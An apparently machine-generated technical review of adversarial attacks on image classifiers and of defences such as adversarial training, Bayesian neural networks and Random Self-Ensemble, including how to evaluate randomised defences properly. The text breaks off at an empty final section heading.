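# Bayesian neural networks as a defence against adversarial examples: learned weight randomness compared with fixed noise and adversarial training

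## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and Bayesian neural networks

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network gives high probability to the right labels on a large set of example pictures. Around 2013, researchers noticed that networks that do this very well on ordinary pictures fail on pictures that someone has deliberately altered by amounts too small for a person to see. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a photograph of a bagel that a network labels as a piano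 after such an alteration.

Adversarial training defends a network by training it on altered pictures. Another defence makes the network random, so that an attacker cannot know exactly which function will process the picture. The designer can set the size of the random noise by hand, or use a Bayesian neural network (BNN), which learns from data how much each weight should vary. Researchers disagree about whether learned randomness protects better than hand-set noise, and about whether either adds anything to adversarial training.

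### Finding an adversarial example

Write x for a picture, y for its correct label and θ for the weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is small when the network gives y a high probability and large when it does not; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. An attacker looks for a change δ to the picture that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

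The L-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget, so the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. Some work instead uses the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a large change to a few pixels. The input x + δ is an adversarial example if it gets a wrong label. The attacker uses the loss as a stand-in for a wrong label because the loss has a slope to follow.

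*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation, based on a weighted sum, of why such small changes suffice. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average magnitude m. Raising each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative increases the sum by εmn. This increase grows with n, even though no input changes by more than ε. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, so shifting each by 0.03 in this way increases the sum by about 92m.

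The same reasoning gives an attack. Near the original picture, treat the loss as if it were linear, and take the largest step the budget allows in the direction that raises it:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which requires one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and gave the wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

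A network's loss is not really linear, and an attacker with more time can take many small steps and look at the slope again after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

where t counts the steps, α is the size of one step, and Π is the projection, which pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. One step of size ε from the original picture is FGSM again. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget. To see how far the starting point matters, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of pictures, and the final losses lay close together with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack which uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. That is an observation on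 particular networks, and it has a known gap. A network can have gradients that are nearly zero or point the wrong way, in which case PGD fails although adversarial examples exist. The field's name for this is gradient masking.

Both attacks assume a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model. (A black-box attacker sees only the outputs.) If the network is random, a white-box attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the next draw, so a competent attacker targets the average over draws.

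The commonly used budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 go back to Mądry and colleagues. Both assume pixel values between 0 and 1, so the CIFAR-10 budget is about 0.031, or 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The larger budget works for MNIST because its digits are almost pure black and white. With a budget above 0.5, an attacker could turn every picture into the same grey square and defeat any classifier. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) lists the leaderboard's budgets as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and 0.5 in the L2 norm for CIFAR-10.

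*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors identify the altered images almost without error. This objection matters for protecting a working system, but it matters less for comparing defences, as long as they are all tested with the same perturbation budget. In practice the budgets differ slightly. *ADV-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), which first trained BNNs on adversarial examples at the scale of CIFAR-10, reports its headline result at 0.035, whereas 8/255 is about 0.031.

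### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on their own attack, weighting clean pictures and FGSM versions of them equally in the training loss and recomputing the FGSM versions as the network changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network still gave its remaining wrong answers an average probability of 81.4%. However, when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples at large budgets, the networks learned to handle only the narrow set of pictures that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

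Their remedy was to write down what a robust network should achieve and to train for that:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over pictures and labels. The inner maximum is the attack defined above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training, applied to the worst picture within the budget instead of the original. In practice one alternates. For each batch of pictures, run PGD against the weights as they now stand (seven steps of size 2/255 in the CIFAR-10 experiments), then update the weights on the attacked pictures as though they were the data. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, says that this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum exact. Neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues concede as much and point to their training curves, in which the loss under attack falls steadily all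 the same.

If the inner maximum were exact, a low enough worst-case loss would guarantee that no permitted change fools the network. PGD finds a high loss but cannot certify that it is the highest, so adversarial training provides empirical robustness, and the evidence for it is only as strong as the attacks people have tried.

On CIFAR-10, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on clean pictures with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Against white-box attacks at 8/255, the adversarially trained network classified 56.1% of pictures correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Only the attack changed between these tests, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is reported with it. MNIST was much easier, and adversarial training reached 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack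 tested, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. Training with seven attack steps adds seven gradient computations to every weight update, so it takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training. The method also needs large networks. Small ones trained against PGD sometimes collapsed to giving every picture the same label.

Adversarial training became the baseline because its rivals did worse under careful testing, although it lowered clean accuracy by eight points and the network still failed on more than half of the attacked pictures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking and gave way to attacks designed around it. The study also attacked the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and did not overturn its claims, but noted that the method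 was hard to run at the scale of ImageNet and that training against L-infinity changes gives only limited protection against other kinds. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) still judged that, at the usual budgets, only results achieved with adversarial training had stood the test of time. Later adversarially trained networks have also well exceeded the 45.8%. Beating an ordinary undefended network is therefore only weak evidence that a random network is a good defence.

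Training on randomly changed pictures would take far less computation than PGD training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it as a control. Adding or subtracting ε at random at each pixel gave an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM examples, and drawing each change evenly from the range between −ε and ε gave 90.4%, against 89.4% with no such training. They explain that a random change is, on average, at right angles to any given direction, so it almost never resembles the one that does harm. However, these experiments used noise only during training, so they don't test the random defences discussed here, which keep their noise on when the network makes predictions.

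### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight. The Bayesian approach treats the weights w as unknown quantities and asks how plausible each setting of them is, given the training data D. It needs a prior p(w), which states how plausible each setting was before any data, commonly a bell curve around zero for every weight. It also needs the likelihood p(D | w), the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training set. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

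p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, but the evidence, p(D), is the integral of the numerator over all possible settings. That integral has one dimension for every weight, and there are often millions of weights, so nobody can evaluate it by formula or by brute force.

To classify a new picture x, a BNN averages over the posterior instead of trusting one network:

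p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, wᵢ)

In the practical version, on the right-hand side, we draw M settings of the weights, run the picture through each, average the class probabilities and choose the label with the highest average. This takes M passes through the network. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found that the probability of the correct label varied between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from draw to draw on some CIFAR-10 pictures. If the draws have different weak spots, a change to the picture that fools one might not fool the others, but disagreement on clean pictures does not establish that their weak spots differ.

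The exact posterior cannot be computed in practice, so every practical BNN approximates it. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), an introduction to the subject, divides the methods into those that replace the integral with optimisation and those that replace it with sampling.

Variational inference is the optimising kind. One picks a simple family of distributions q(w) and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The mean-field choice gives each weight its own bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and makes all the weights independent. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The unknown p(D) enters this divergence only as a constant, so one can drop it and maximise what remains, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

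ELBO = E[ log p(D | w) ] − KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) ), with w drawn from q

The first term measures how well the sampled networks fit the data, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior. If the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s₀, the penalty per weight is log(s₀/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s₀²) − ½. This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = s₀, so with no data every weight would stay as noisy as the prior. A BNN learns how much noise to give each weight because the data reduce the noise on weights that matter for the fit and leave the rest noisy.

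Maximising the ELBO by gradient steps requires a slope with respect to μ and σ, and a random draw has no obvious slope. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, get round this by writing each weight as

w = μ + σ · noise

with the noise drawn from a standard bell curve that does not depend on μ or σ. Once the noise has a value, w is an ordinary function of μ and σ. Each training step draws noise, forms the weights, and computes the usual gradient for those weights. That gradient serves directly for the update of μ; multiplied by the noise and a scaling factor it also serves for σ, with further terms for the KL charge. Blundell and colleagues called the algorithm Bayes by Backprop, after backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network. It doubles the number of parameters and otherwise resembles normal training. The price is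 the independence assumption. Liu and colleagues, who adopt the method for its speed, admit that weights in the same image filter are probably highly correlated, so that q may lie far from the true posterior. A single bell curve per weight also covers only one peak of a posterior that has many.

Many networks already used dropout, which can serve as a substitute that takes less computation. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, to stop the network from memorising its data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training with dropout amounts to fitting a particular q to the posterior of a related statistical model, the deep Gaussian process. In this q, whole columns of a weight matrix are randomly either present or zero. Monte Carlo dropout applies the result by leaving dropout on at prediction time, running the picture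 through the network T times and averaging the outputs. It needs no change to a network already trained with dropout. The method falls between learned and fixed noise, because training shapes the matrices that the random zeros act on, but the dropout rate is normally chosen by hand (0.1 or 0.2 in one set of Gal and Ghahramani's experiments).

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a sampling method and assumes no simple shape for the posterior. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, explains it through a frictionless puck sliding over a hilly surface. The puck's position is the current setting of the weights, and the surface's height is minus the logarithm of p(D | w) p(w), so plausible settings lie in the valleys. The evidence drops out here too, because it would only shift the whole surface up or down by a constant, and the puck's motion depends only on slopes. The algorithm gives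 the puck a random push and follows its path in small "leapfrog" steps, each of which updates the momentum by half a step, the position by a full step, and the momentum by another half step. At the end of the path, it accepts or rejects the new position based on the total energy. Exact motion would conserve energy and always be accepted, so the test corrects for the error from using finite steps. If the algorithm runs for long enough, the accepted positions are draws from the true posterior.

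Running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) for long enough is difficult because every leapfrog step needs a gradient over the whole training set. For a modest network on CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues used 70,248 leapfrog steps per draw and kept 720 draws. They spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips, and the computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They present HMC as a tool for studying posteriors and say it is not a practical method. Feng and colleagues, who call it the "gold standard", put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. Any claim about how the Bayesian posterior behaves under attack therefore rests either on HMC in small networks or on substitutes of uncertain quality in larger ones.

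Fixed noise, learned weight randomness and adversarial training could be compared using three classifiers with the same architecture and training pictures. The first adds random noise of a hand-set size at its layers, in training and in use, as in Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), the method Liu and colleagues criticised for adding noise "blindly". The second has a learned distribution over its weights. The third has no randomness and has gone through adversarial training. Liu and colleagues' own network, Adv-BNN, combines the second and third approaches, so a win over RSE could come from either the learned distribution or the attacked pictures used in training. The comparison would measure how many pictures each classifier gets right against an attacker who knows everything about it except the next random draw, and how much accuracy on clean pictures it gives up.

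## How to attack a network whose output is random

An attacker who knows the distribution of a network's weights, but not the next draw, has to find one altered image that will fool the network on future draws. Ordinary PGD does not suit this task because it follows the gradient of one fixed loss, and a random network's loss changes with every draw. If accuracy stays high under PGD, the network may be robust, or the attack may have followed uninformative gradients. Zimmermann (2019) warned in *Comment on Adv-BNN* that an evaluator sees the same result in both cases.

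### Why a single draw misleads

The attacks on random networks keep the FGSM or PGD step and differ in g, the gradient whose sign they follow. The simplest choice is to draw one new setting of the weights, wᵗ, at each step and use its gradient:

g = ∇ₓ L(wᵗ, xᵗ, y)

Liu and colleagues tested Adv-BNN with an attack that computes each step's gradient from a single draw of the weights, which Zimmermann calls naive PGD. Each step uses only the sign of each slope, and a single draw often gets that sign wrong, even though its gradient is correct on average and networks routinely learn from noisy gradients. Suppose the slope at some pixel varies from draw to draw along a bell curve whose mean is 0.3 of its standard deviation. One draw then has the right sign 62% of the time, the average of 10 draws 83% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 99.9% of the time. New draws at later steps cancel some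 of the error, so naive PGD can still make progress, but much of its computation is wasted.

In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed how much a weak attack can overstate the robustness of a random network. One defence it examined, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in each layer, and its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. The paper's attack averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step and corrected a division by numbers close to zero. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

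Another defence resized each ImageNet picture at random and padded it with blank pixels. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on the whole distribution of patterns as computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients* carried out that attack by sampling patterns during the optimisation, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. The earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set, so its altered pictures failed when the defence used new patterns.

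### The average loss and the loss of the average

The obvious repair is to draw K settings of the weights at every step and average their gradients:

g = (1/K) Σ ∇ₓ L(wₖ, xᵗ, y)

Zimmermann calls this averaged PGD, or A-PGD, and used it in the retest that removed Adv-BNN's reported advantage. It raises the average loss over the draws. However, a BNN chooses its label from the average of the class probabilities, so one can also attack that prediction directly:

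g = ∇ₓ [ −log( (1/K) Σ p(y | xᵗ, wₖ) ) ]

Both attacks are called expectation over transformation (EOT). *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) uses the name for averaging gradients, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for taking the loss of the averaged prediction. They recommend using the averaged prediction because averaging gradients is a weaker attack when the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is.

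An example with two classes shows why. On each draw, the network computes a logit z, a raw score for the true class relative to the other, and converts it into the true class's probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). (With more than two classes, there is one logit per class, and softmax converts them into probabilities.) Suppose the true class gets probabilities of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.02 on three draws. The third draw is already wrong, but the average is 0.66, so the network still gives the right label.

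The slope of −log p with respect to z is −(1 − p). The gradient of the average loss is therefore

−(1/3) · (0.02 ∇z₁ + 0.02 ∇z₂ + 0.98 ∇z₃)

The third draw has 96% of the total weight, so the attacker uses nearly the whole budget on a draw that already misclassifies the input. This gains almost nothing, because the average would still be 0.65 even if the third probability fell to zero. To change the label, the attacker has to lower at least one of the other two probabilities.

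The gradient of the loss of the average is

−[ p₁(1 − p₁) ∇z₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ∇z₂ + p₃(1 − p₃) ∇z₃ ] / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)

Each product p(1 − p) is 0.98 × 0.02, or 0.0196, so the three draws have equal weight and the attacker looks for a change that lowers p in all of them. The two losses also differ in value. With two classes, a prediction is wrong once its loss passes log 2, or 0.69. The loss of the average prediction is only 0.42, so the attack has not yet worked, although the average loss of 1.32 would suggest that it had.

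More generally, with the loss of the average, each draw's loss gradient is weighted by the probability that draw still gives the true label. But if the three probabilities were 0.9999, 0.9999 and 0.3, the products would be about 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.21, and this attack too would concentrate on the third draw while the other two kept the label right. An attacker can avoid this problem by working with logits, which do not flatten out when a network is confident. The two averages also have the same gradient if the loss is linear in the network's outputs. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, give the example of the margin, which is the true class's score minus that of one fixed rival.

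### Attacking the network at the posterior mean

Averaging over K draws multiplies the cost of every step by K. An attack with 100 steps, 10 draws per step and 5 random restarts needs 5,000 gradient computations for each picture. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, proposed to avoid sampling altogether. They set every weight to its posterior mean, attack the resulting ordinary network, and give the altered picture to the BNN:

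g = ∇ₓ L(E[w], x, y)

The tests used small mean-field networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format. One FGSM step on the mean network did as much damage as FGSM averaged over five draws on MNIST, or seven on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the single step was 4.2 times as fast, taking 88 milliseconds per batch instead of 366.

Ten-step PGD with two weight draws per step matched the posterior-mean attack on Fashion-MNIST and beat it on MNIST, but the posterior-mean attack is weak. Running PGD on the mean network, which uses the average weights, did not help because the altered images overfitted to that network and worked less well on the BNN. A network's outputs are not linear in its weights, so the mean network does not compute the average of the sampled networks' outputs, and even an exact attack on it targets the wrong function.

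The posterior-mean attack is more useful when an evaluator or designer needs to generate many attacks quickly. Däubener and colleagues also trained MNIST networks on attacked pictures in 30% of batches, which took 134 seconds with the posterior-mean attack and 1,067 seconds with PGD at ten draws per step. Only PGD with five or ten draws per step consistently produced more robust networks. An evaluator can also attack the mean network first, then continue from that result by attacking the sampled predictions. High accuracy under the posterior-mean attack alone is weak evidence that a BNN is robust.

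### How many draws are enough

Däubener and Fischer explain the effect of sampling through the angle between two directions. The attacker computes a change δ from one set of draws, and the network then makes its prediction from another. Let m be the margin in the prediction draws, v its gradient with respect to the picture, and α the angle between δ and the direction in which this margin falls fastest. If the network is roughly linear near the picture, the label survives the attack when

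m > ‖δ‖ · ‖v‖ · cos α

where the bars denote L2 lengths. For an ordinary network the attacker can bring α to zero. For a random one the two sets of draws differ, so cos α stays below 1 and part of the attack is wasted. More draws on the attacker's side reduce the angle, and in their experiments accuracy fell as the number of attack draws rose from 1 to 100. It cannot reach zero while the prediction itself remains random.

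Predicting from more draws makes the defender's output less random, but Däubener and Fischer found that it makes the network hardly any easier to attack. Under a one-step attack averaged over 100 draws, a BNN on Fashion-MNIST kept 35.8% accuracy when it predicted from one draw and 36.5% when it predicted from 100. For a dropout network on CIFAR-10, the figures were 47.2% and 47.0%. More prediction draws shrink the angle α, but they also shorten v, because slopes that point in different directions cancel in the average. The expected value of ‖v‖ · cos α does not change.

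When the prediction is averaged over enough draws, it is practically a fixed function with an ordinary gradient, and its robustness no longer depends on the attacker not knowing the next draw. If such a network still resists attack, it does so because its average gradient is small or its margin is wide, and a deterministic network could have both properties.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) studied defences that clean pictures with a diffusion model, a random image generator. It found that EOT's averaged gradient matched the gradient of the next run only slightly better than the gradient from a different random run did. It concludes that EOT works more like a transfer attack, which is computed on one model and used on another, and therefore overstates how robust the defence is. However, the mismatch is a real advantage for the defender if the next draw is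 secret, because every attack then has to transfer to it, unless the attacker can learn or control the random seed.

Evaluators typically use between 5 and 20 draws per step, and the number can decide the result. *DRIFT* (2025) attacked a random defence with PGD and raised the number of draws per step from 5 to 20. Robust accuracy fell by 5.8 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, more than 6 of those points came from the increase from 10 draws to 20, so accuracy had not clearly levelled off at 20. Feng and colleagues used 10 draws per step against plain BNNs, with 100 for the final prediction, and saw no need for more because the attacks already succeeded. Ten draws may be enough to break a defence, but if it survives ten, the evaluator needs to add more until accuracy stops falling.

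### Testing for gradient masking

Averaging over draws deals only with random gradients, which *Obfuscated Gradients* calls "stochastic gradients". The paper also describes two other causes of gradient masking. Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong, for instance because the defence rounds its inputs. Exploding or vanishing gradients become too large or too small to use, typically after a very long chain of computation. A BNN can have several of these problems at once. Däubener and colleagues found that their networks were often so confident that the probability of the right class effectively reached 1, which left no gradient, so they switched to a loss computed from the logits.

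Masking can arise in many ways, so evaluators look for its symptoms. *Attacking Adversarial Defences* reports that such checks have become a requirement for papers on random defences. The first check is to use more draws per step. Another is to raise the budget, which should always make the attack more successful. With no limit, accuracy should fall to zero, and if it doesn't, the attack is at fault. Similarly, PGD should do better than FGSM, and an attack that uses gradients should do better than one that doesn't. In a transfer test, the evaluator computes altered pictures on another network, such as a deterministic one of the same design. If these fool the defence more often than a direct attack does, the defence's own gradients are misleading.

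*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) applies these checks to a random network that classifies 86.8% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Accuracy drops to 76.1% under PGD with 100 steps, 5 restarts and 5 draws per step, and it falls steadily as the number of steps rises. It is 76.6% under a version of AutoAttack for random defences and 81.8% under Square Attack, which searches without gradients. According to the paper, this ordering suggests that the gradients are informative.

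The evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that randomness also interferes with black-box attacks, so Square Attack might have done badly for that reason alone. The experiments in *DRIFT* also show that five draws per step can be too few.

Lucas and colleagues propose removing the randomness before testing. They fix the random seed so that the defence uses the same noise for every picture, then attack it as they would an ordinary network. For a BNN, this means drawing a few settings of the weights once and reusing them. They tried fixed seeds on randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of a picture. With about five or more copies, PGD did equally well against the fixed and random versions, so they attribute the robustness to the voting rather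 than the attacker's uncertainty.

Lucas and colleagues also tested a defence that cleans pictures with a diffusion model. It kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and 88% with fresh noise. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning step. But alternating between two known patterns adds very little uncertainty, because an attacker could easily average over both. The rise from 67% to 83% more probably reflects an attack that could not handle changing noise, in which case the 88% is too high.

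A fixed seed also allows a check that needs no gradients. Lucas and colleagues pick between one and six random directions in the space of images and test a grid of points along them, all within the perturbation budget. They then run PGD in the same small region and compare the results. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable image that any method found. They also tested k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and was already known to mask gradients. The grid found 95% of the vulnerable images, compared with 63% for a single run of PGD and 91% for PGD with 20 restarts. PGD missed adversarial examples because the gradients did not lead to them. The grid check cannot show that a network is robust, because it covers at most six of the thousands of dimensions in which an image can change.

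### Errors in the attack code

An attack can also fail because of a mistake in the software. Feng and colleagues examined the published code behind several claims that BNNs are robust and drew up seven rules from the errors they found:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits the network. For a random network with a convex loss, attack the loss of the averaged prediction.
2. Make sure that the code does not apply softmax twice.
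3. Fix the normalisation layers, but leave dropout and all other randomness on.
4. Watch the gradients during the attack. They should never vanish to zero.
5. Raise the budget. If the network then breaks, check for gradient masking. If it does not, attack a deterministic network with weights from the posterior, or a few fixed draws.
6. If PGD fails, try a stronger standard attack such as AutoAttack.
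7. Fit the attack to the way the system uses the network, including its uncertainty estimates.

The double softmax arises because standard attack packages expect logits and apply softmax themselves. A BNN has to apply softmax to each draw before averaging, so it outputs probabilities, and the package then applies softmax again. If the network is certain of one class out of ten, it outputs 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and the second softmax reduces the 1 to 0.23. All predictions now look nearly even, and the gradient no longer points in the direction where the true loss rises fastest. All the earlier work that Feng and colleagues examined contained this error.

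Numerical overflow has a similar effect. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads the others by about 17, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. PGD then leaves the picture unchanged, and the evaluator records a success for the defence. Feng and colleagues avoided this by dividing the logits by 100 when computing the attack, then testing the altered pictures on the original network. The division restores the gradients without changing which class has the highest logit in any draw.

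Normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values, use the statistics of the current batch during training. If they still do so during a test, the prediction for one picture depends on the others in its batch, and a detector may separate clean from attacked pictures only because they were in separate batches.

Some systems rely on the BNN's uncertainty, for instance to reject doubtful pictures. Feng and colleagues wrote a two-stage attack for such systems, called PGD+. It uses 40 steps to produce a wrong label and another 40 to make the network more certain, all within the original budget. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks that steer the whole predicted distribution towards one the attacker chooses. On a BNN trained on MNIST, these attacks were meant to make the network unsure about real digits and sure about pictures of letters.

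### Repeated attempts

A random network can label the same altered picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as a successful attack. *Obfuscated Gradients* tried counting an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, a criterion that favours the defence. Even so, the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning fell below 10% at a perturbation size of 0.031.

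A real attacker may need only one success. If a network labels a given picture correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it labels the picture correctly all N times with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.98 and 50 attempts, that is 36%. The attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly, without gradients or any knowledge of the network. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. A network with a fixed seed gives the same answer every time. On average over pictures, it is as likely as the random version to be right on the first attempt, and more likely to be right on every attempt when there are several.

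One study measured the effect of repeated attempts on randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, using 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture. With fresh noise on each attempt, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 copies. Larger votes help because they push the probability of an error on each attempt towards 0 or 1 for most pictures, but pictures near the boundary between two classes remain exposed. If the seed is fixed instead, an attacker may learn it, and the mathematical guarantee that comes with randomised smoothing no longer holds.

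Repeated attempts can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If the attack software checks the label after every step and stops at the first error, it may record a lucky draw as a success. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) recommends saving the altered pictures and classifying them again with many new draws. When it did this with pictures from an earlier attack on a diffusion defence, robust accuracy was substantially higher than in the attack's original results. To measure the robustness of a BNN's averaged prediction, an evaluator should therefore use separate draws for the attack and the final test, and report the success of repeated attempts separately.

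## The case for fixed noise

Fixed noise is appealing largely because it adds almost no computation to training. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that several different networks voting together resist attacks better than one. But storing many networks takes a lot of memory. AlexNet, an early image classifier, needs 240 megabytes, so 100 copies need 24 gigabytes. It is also hard to find many different networks that are all accurate. A network with random noise inside it acts as a slightly different network on every run, yet needs no more memory than a single network.

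### How Random Self-Ensemble works

Random Self-Ensemble (RSE) puts a noise layer before every convolution, the operation in which a network slides small filters across the picture or across an earlier layer's output. The noise layer adds an independent random number to each value v that passes through it:

v → v + ε, with ε drawn from a bell curve of mean 0 and standard deviation σ

For VGG16, a standard image classifier, Liu and colleagues tried four settings of σ on CIFAR-10 and chose σ = 0.2 before the first convolution and 0.1 before the others. With pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.2 is more than six times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031, although the noise's direction is random.

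During training, the algorithm draws new noise for every layer at each step, computes the gradient of the loss through the noisy network, and updates the weights. To classify a picture, it averages the class probabilities over n noisy runs, as a BNN does over draws of its weights. The main experiments used n = 50, but accuracy on clean pictures hardly improved beyond n = 10.

Training minimises the average loss of single noisy runs, whereas the prediction uses the average of their probabilities. Jensen's inequality connects the two. Because −log is a convex function,

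E[ −log p(y | x, ε) ] ≥ −log E[ p(y | x, ε) ]

where E is the average over the noise. The left side is the training loss and the right side is the loss of the averaged prediction, so training lowers an upper bound on the loss that matters at prediction time. The gap can be large: in the earlier example with three draws, the two sides were 1.32 and 0.42.

Liu and colleagues then replace the true label on the right with the ensemble's predicted label. The inequality still holds, because the predicted label has the highest average probability. But the right side now measures only the ensemble's confidence, so a confidently wrong ensemble also scores well. Only the version with the true label relates to accuracy, and it covers only unattacked images. That version also holds for any kind of randomness, including dropout and the random weights of a BNN, so it gives no reason to prefer noise of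 a fixed size.

### Does noise limit the slope of the loss?

A separate argument for why RSE resists attacks is that training with noise is equivalent to penalising the loss's Lipschitz constant, L, which is the steepest rate at which the loss can change as the image changes. Changing the image by ‖δ‖ can raise the loss by at most L‖δ‖, so a small L would protect the network.

The derivation treats the loss ℓ as a function of the noise and expands it around zero noise:

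E[ ℓ(ε) ] ≈ ℓ(0) + E[ εᵀ∇ℓ(0) ] + ½ E[ εᵀHε ] = ℓ(0) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

The middle term disappears because the noise has mean zero. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, and its trace Tr(H), the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total curvature of the loss. Training with small noise therefore adds a penalty on curvature. Liu and colleagues then assume that the loss is convex and replace Tr(H) with L.

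This last step fails because curvature and slope are different. A loss that rises in a straight line with a slope of 1,000 has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 but no curvature, so the noise adds no penalty. The loss of a deep network is also not convex in its inputs, so curvatures of 100 in one direction and −100 in another cancel out in the trace. Even for a convex loss, the argument only places the trace between the largest entry of H and d times that entry, where d, the number of random values, runs to thousands. The expansion also assumes small noise, and 0.2 is not obviously small.

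A weaker claim does hold. Take a network with two classes, built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Its logit z is made up of straight pieces, so away from the joins all of the curvature comes from the cross-entropy loss:

Tr(H) = p(1 − p) · ‖∇z‖²

Here p is the probability of the true class and ∇z is the slope of the logit with respect to the noise. The noise penalises steep logits, but the penalty is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and only about 0.02 when p = 0.98. A network can therefore avoid most of the penalty by becoming more confident, without making its logits less steep. Some gain in robustness is plausible, but the derivation does not guarantee it.

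### What the experiments found

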